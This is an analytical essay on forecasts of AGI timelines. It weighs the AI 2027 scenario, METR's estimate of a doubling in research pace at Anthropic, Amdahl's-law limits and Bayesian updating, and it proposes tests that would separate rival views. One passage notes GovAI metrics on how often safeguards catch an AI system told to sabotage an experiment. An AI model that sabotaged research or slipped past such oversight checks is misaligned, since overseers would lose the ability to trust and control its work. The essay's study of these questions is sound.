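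Few forecasters publish predictions this specific or list their own mistakes, and the *AI 2027* team's record is evidence that it understands the near future of AI well. But the team chose the measures and graded the predictions itself, and most of them came from the scenario's less controversial part. Someone who expected coding tools to keep improving quickly and then level off would also have scored well. The successes of early 2026 hardly test the claim that separates *AI 2027* from other forecasts, which is that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce superintelligence in about a year.

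METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. That put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

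Within a week of the report, all of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Some of the new calculations extrapolate recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Another keeps only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate and gives a median of February 2027.

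That last result deserves particular caution, because when events fall outside 96% of a model's runs, the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The group lists several possible faults in the model and has not settled on one. METR's estimate could also be too high, since its own range includes lower values. Anyone who trusted the August model would have to believe the new figure a little less, because the model gave it such a low probability.

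The speed-up was also partly known already. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had reported one of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in documents published with Claude Opus 5.5.

### An automated coder is not human-level AI

Time horizons and coding uplift measure work that AI companies do on computers. A forecast of human-level AI needs further assumptions to extend these measurements to everything else people do.

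| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Software engineering well enough that an AI company would give up all its human engineers before it gave up AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research well enough that a company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |
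| Transformative AGI (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | Nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less |

An automated coder can write and test programs, but someone must still decide which experiments are worth running. The group calls this skill "research taste" and models its growth separately. Even an AI system with good taste must wait for experiments to finish, and these need computing power that faster programming doesn't supply. The group's August model slowed this stage a little by accounting for the training a new system needs before it benefits from better software.

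People disagree about how long it would take to get from an automated coder to TED-AI. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an automated coder slightly sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed for hidden delays by assuming a 25% chance that this step could not take less than six months. He also allowed for AI speeding up chip production, which makes very long waits less likely.

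Another drawback of the first two milestones is that they depend on whether a company would rather give up AI or its engineers. Companies can keep both, so nobody will see which they would choose, and forecasters could disagree for months about whether an automated coder already exists.

Even TED-AI is easier to achieve than transformative AGI or HLMI, because it excludes physical work and need not be cheap. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems close that gap by designing robots that build more robots, in an industrial boom that starts in 2028. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave cheap, capable robots a 60% chance by 2043. If the scenario is right about what superintelligence can do, their estimate is far too low. But Sanders suspected that robots would need years of slow practice in the real world to learn many skills. If so, transformative AGI might not arrive by 2043 even if TED-AI arrives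 in 2028.

### What each case stands on

Different assumptions about regulation and war explain little of the disagreement. Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically possible, or at least that nobody deliberately slows it down much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for such delays, but leaving out all five of their derailment steps would raise their estimate only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

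Their conclusion depends mainly on assuming that chips, costs, robots and learning remain difficult obstacles even after AI becomes very good at research. The 16% for running costs lowers the result most, but raising it to 100% would give only 2.5%. To get a high probability, a reader has to believe that success at one step makes nearly all the others much easier. The AI Futures case depends on the same belief. Without it, a steady trend still leads to an automated coder around the end of the decade, but superintelligence does not follow within a year.

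METR's report therefore favors the case for early arrival, because it found acceleration where we would expect it if that case were right. It doesn't show that the acceleration will continue to superintelligence or spread to factories. If the pace doubled and then rose no further, an arrival date 16 years away would move eight years closer, which is important but far short of an intelligence explosion.

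The two forecasts also differ greatly in how they could be refuted. If transformative AGI arrives before 2043, almost nobody will defend an estimate of 0.4%. If it doesn't, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders will gain little support, because someone who gave it a 20% chance also gave this outcome an 80% chance, and the likelihood ratio in their favor would be only 1.25. The individual steps in their forecast could provide more information sooner, especially if the cost of AI work equal to a person's fell below $25 an hour by 2030 across a wide range of jobs.

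The April 2025 scenario was hard to refute by the end of 2027 because its authors' median forecasts were already later than that. Their new forecast is much riskier. Suppose one of them now gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while a sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favor will be about three, after only fourteen months. But the forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for one. Unless the forecasters say beforehand how much of a slowdown would void the forecast, the two sides could still disagree in 2028 about whether it had failed.

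## What a strong case would contain, and what evidence should move an assessor

The argument over *AI 2027* could outlast the scenario's own deadline, because the two sides may interpret the same events differently. This difficulty came up in July 2025, when CSET, the Georgetown research center, held a workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among participants that AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones, but disagreement about whether this would make progress accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the question, because each camp can explain results that seem to contradict its view.

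### Four views of automated research

Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could play out. In the "explosion" view, AI does a growing share of the research, the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold and beyond, and faster progress soon overcomes the remaining obstacles to automation. In the "fizzle" view, AI takes over just as much of the work, but the extra research yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early.

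The third view applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes a share p of the research s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

AI that did half of the work instantly would double the pace, and no further improvement on that half would help. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 90% of the work. In the fourth view, the "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so they remain central to research even if it goes very fast.

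The workshop showed how easily people can defend such views against contrary evidence. Someone who expects slow progress might cite AI's struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard. An opponent can reply that the software connecting the model to the computer is poor, and that performance will jump once it improves. Someone who expects fast progress might cite the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. A sceptic can reply that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means AI will reach the next obstacle sooner. Either reply may be right, but people who think of a reply only after seeing the result never have to lower their confidence.

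### How much an observation should count

The remedy is to ask, before looking, how probable the observation would be on each view. The likelihood ratio then determines how far to move:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true / chance of the observation if it is false)

Suppose an assessor gives early arrival a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If an observation has a 60% chance of occurring when arrival is near and a 30% chance when it is not, seeing it doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the chances are 60% and 55%, the assessor should move only from 20% to 21%, however impressive the observation looks.

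The same rule applies to several views at once. The table uses invented figures for an assessor who starts by giving each of the four views a 25% probability.

| View | Chance that AI eventually doubles the pace of research | Belief after seeing that | Chance of a tenfold pace with almost no human work | Belief after seeing that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 60% | 29% | 30% | 88% |
| Fizzle | 50% | 24% | 2% | 6% |
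| Amdahl's law | 40% | 19% | 1% | 3% |
| Expanding pie | 60% | 29% | 1% | 3% |

All four views are compatible with a doubling, so seeing one would hardly help an assessor choose between them. The tenfold speed-up is less likely than a doubling on every view, including the explosion view, but seeing it would nearly settle which view is right.

### What the evidence of 2026 is worth

For example, an assessor at the start of 2026 might have given a 20% chance that AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel defines it, will exist by the end of 2035.

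Models have since reached the top of many tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on all of Anthropic's evaluations of cyber skills for them to measure further improvement. Both people who expect AGI soon and prominent sceptics predicted this kind of result. *AI as Normal Technology* had already accepted in 2025 that AI might beat experts on most benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. High scores are therefore very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

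Anthropic's own figures are somewhat more informative. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the share that the company announced in September, up from under 1% in February. Someone expecting AGI soon would predict this rise, but a sceptic would also expect AI to take over the tasks that are easiest to specify. The ratings were also made by Anthropic's own models. Even at face value, the figure can't account for a large acceleration. If the 26% is a share of research time and the work that Claude leads took no time, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35. Any doubling would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead.

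New mathematical results are harder to dismiss as the product of training for a test. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that software can check. A sceptic can object that gains in fields with checkable answers may not carry over to messy work without a clear correct answer, a possibility that the policy research group IFP lists among the things that could limit AI.

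### A doubling at Anthropic

Until November, sceptics could also argue that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of research pace. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

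METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI's own contribution still falls a little short of a doubling, but this shortfall is no longer much of an argument for the sceptics.

The estimate is less firm than "twice as fast" suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent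 speed-up as of August.

On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) offers another reading of the same scores in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrawing METR's chart with a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This fits the data quite well, but a jump alone does not, so both readings include some acceleration. If part of the gain was a single jump, though, the next year should bring about 1.6 years' worth of progress at the old rate, not 1.9.

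An assessor has to allow for the chance that the report is wrong. Suppose a real doubling by October 2026 had a 20% chance if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 5% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of four. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if there was one and 10% of the time if there wasn't. The chance of reading such a report is then

- 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% if AGI arrives by 2035
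- 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5% if it does not

The ratio drops from four to about 1.8. Better access to the evidence could bring it much of the way back to four, even though what happened at Anthropic would be the same.

These chances are low on both sides because hardly anyone predicted the result. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and the AI Futures forecasters' August model had also put a very low probability on so large a speed-up. Such a result can still favor one side if it should have surprised the other side more.

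### Failures at open-ended research, short tasks and slow adoption

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set AI agents to work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. That project apparently had a score to improve, while in the first study the original authors judged the quality of the research. Both results fit the view that AI does best where success is easy to measure, but they are weak evidence because one study had only two questions and the other only two human researchers.

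Records of real work challenge the early-arrival case most directly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, AI handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Naam also finds that this figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict.

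Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The slow growth is a more serious problem for anyone who expects AGI soon, though the data cover only a few months at one company.

Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. AI that reliably does only 15-minute jobs could still double a researcher's pace by doing hundreds of them, as long as someone chooses which jobs need doing. The two sources therefore disagree less about what is happening now than about which measurement better indicates when AI will manage without that person. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.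 METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but a company can also spend more on staff, data or experiments.

Business figures are mixed and hardly favor either side. The consultancy McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Sceptics expected slow adoption, but Kokotajlo also expected the wider economy to look ordinary until after AI had transformed AI research.

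The table puts rough numbers on each item. They are illustrative judgments, which anyone can replace with their own.

| Evidence | Chance if AGI arrives by 2035 | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models saturate many benchmarks | 95% | 85% | 1.12 |
| Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its AI research | 60% | 45% | 1.33 |
| AI produces new mathematics | 70% | 55% | 1.27 |
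| METR reports a doubling at Anthropic | 24% | 13.5% | 1.78 |
| Authors reject AI's open-ended research | 70% | 85% | 0.82 |
| AI is reliable only on real tasks of minutes | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Adoption is modest but revenue grows fast | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |

If the items were independent, the ratios would multiply to 1.85 and the assessor's estimate would rise from 20% to 32%. But the first three all result from the rapid improvement of the leading models. If the assessor counts them as one item with a ratio of 1.33, the estimate rises only to about 25%. The year's evidence therefore supports a modest move toward early arrival, and more than half of the rise to 32% depends on counting those three items separately.

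Someone who formed their view in mid-2026 should move even less, because they had already seen many of the benchmark results and should not count them again. Anyone who takes the expert panel's May forecast as a prior and then updates on the spring's news would also be double-counting.

### Measurements that would separate the views

Toner and colleagues propose three kinds of indicator, including broad abilities that current systems lack and tests of AI research itself. The broad abilities include finishing very long tasks, handling messy ones and learning new skills on the fly. The tests rise in level from engineering to running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally setting strategy. The researchers knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, although full automation of AI research depends on both skills. The speed at which AI moves from one level to the next may give some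 warning, but the decisive data might arrive only shortly before full automation.

The third kind is information from inside the companies, such as how they spend their research budgets, the size of the tasks they give to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. This information reflects real work, but it often arrives late and the companies control it. The lead of internal models already matters. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic trained three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to Zvi, the public models alone would still be consistent with a single jump and no change in the rate of progress, but the internal models are not.

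Some of the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code a company produces, are poor guides. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, a commenter considers someone who spends half their time on things other than code. If that other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the useful code they produce. A larger increase would suggest that people were writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Another person in the discussion describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

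Staff opinions have a similar weakness. Toner and colleagues rate researchers' impressions as valuable and easy to gather, but METR (2026) judged in May that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence for the company's conclusions about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

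Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose 14 metrics: five from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from operational records and four from company-wide figures. Several measure whether people can still oversee the research, for example how often safeguards catch an AI system that has been told to sabotage an experiment. These are more useful for judging how dangerous AI is than for predicting when it will reach human level. The table matches four of the other metrics with the views from the CSET workshop, a comparison that Chan and colleagues do not make.

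| Metric | Views it could separate | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Explosion and fizzle | Whether the yearly savings keep growing as AI does more of the research |
| How researchers spend their time | Amdahl's law and expanding pie | Whether people are stuck on the same few tasks or keep moving to new kinds |
| Performance of AI alone and of people working with AI | Explosion and the two views in which people stay necessary | Whether adding a person still improves the result |
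| Computing as a share of research spending | None, on its own | A rise, which could mean automation or simply bigger data centers |

Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best together. A rise in the share of spending that goes to computing would be much more informative if researchers were also spending less time on experiments and AI working alone had begun to outperform mixed teams of people and AI. Comparing AI with mixed teams is expensive because skilled people must do the same tasks under controlled conditions. Companies could report computing's share of spending almost immediately, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially where publishing them would reveal commercial secrets.

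### The standard for a strong case

A strong case, whether for early or late arrival, would do seven things:

1. Define what will arrive, by what date and with what probability.
2. Describe how it will happen, or what will prevent it, with evidence for each link.
3. Rely on measurements by people with no stake in the answer.
4. Make predictions in advance, including some that the other side would reject.
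5. Explain why similar arguments failed in the past and why this one is different.
6. Answer the best rival explanation of the same evidence.
7. Name a result that would show it to be wrong.

The current case for early arrival is weakest on the second requirement. The case usually has four steps: AI does more of the research, this speeds up progress, the speed-up continues, and the resulting systems can do most other work too. The evidence is good for the first step and fair for the second. The main evidence for the third is that METR has not identified a major bottleneck for the next year. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI performs over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but points out that even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend.

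The workshop participants disagreed about the fourth link. Some found it self-evident that AI able to do AI research would succeed at most other things, while others expected each new field to require costly data. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to how much data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how far a field depends on real-world trial and error, where each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research and much less about running a hospital or a mine, so they could automate their own laboratories years before their systems did well elsewhere.

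A case for late arrival also needs a chain of argument. It has to identify an obstacle and show that neither scaling nor AI-assisted research is removing it. Naam's data could begin such a case if the length of real tasks stays nearly flat while benchmark scores climb. To complete it, a sceptic would need to explain why short tasks can't add up to an automated researcher.

Independent measurement is scarce on both sides. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. But Anthropic's redactions make the report hard to check, so outsiders have to trust METR. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges this problem but still thinks the redactions were right. One solution would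 be for several evaluators to see the same evidence and publish separate estimates.

A prediction is of little use without a rule for deciding whether it came true. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and an evaluator with access to its private data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, the public has little chance of settling the question.

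Both camps need to explain why similar arguments have failed before. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 should explain what misled the computer scientists who in 1973 expected human-level machines within twenty years, and why today's forecasts don't repeat the mistake. Having far more computing power is only part of the answer, since earlier optimists could have made the same comparison with their own predecessors. Sceptics have to account for abilities, such as analysing a sentence's grammar, that critics said deep learning lacked shortly before language models acquired them. Their case is stronger if it rests on an obstacle that has persisted through several generations of larger models rather than one noticed recently.

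### Two findings that would justify a large change

If AI systems could match skilled people on at least half of a varied set of three-month projects, that would be strong evidence for early arrival. Suppose an independent group collects forty finished but unpublished projects from fields such as economics, law and engineering design, each of which took skilled people about three months and needed no laboratory work. The group gives AI systems the question, the data and a similar budget for each project, but no help. Judges who don't know who wrote which report compare the AI's work with the original, and rate the AI's at least as good in twenty or more cases. A system with a true success rate of 20% would do that well by luck less than once in 10,000 attempts.

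This would test the top rungs of the ladder, where benchmarks are missing, as well as the link from AI research to other work. A developer couldn't train a model on the answers, because nobody would have published them. A pilot could run in 2027, and full results could be available by the end of 2028. Suppose the chance of success by then is 40% if AGI arrives by 2035 and 4% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is ten, so after a success, an assessor who had put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20% should move to 71%. A sceptic who started at 1% should move only to 9%, so even this result would not end the debate. If the trial failed, the first assessor should move from 20% to about 14%.

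The opposite finding would be that automation kept rising but progress did not speed up. By the end of 2028, independent checks would have to show AI leading most of the research at the largest companies, with spending still growing and no deliberate slowdown. Newly written tests would also have to show capabilities improving no faster during 2027 and 2028 than they did before October 2025. The fizzle view predicts roughly this result, which would be hard to reconcile with an explosion because AI would be leading most of the research without the expected acceleration.

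This finding would not rule out AGI by 2035, since progress at the old rate might still be enough. Suppose the finding has a 6% chance of occurring if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The assessor should then lower the probability of AGI by 2035 from 20% to about 5%. A first reading would be possible at the end of 2027, but the test needs both years because one slow year could easily be a pause between two generations of models.

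The two findings are very unlikely to occur together. These figures imply a 64% chance that neither will have appeared by the end of 2028, in which case the assessor's estimate would be 17%, close to where it started.
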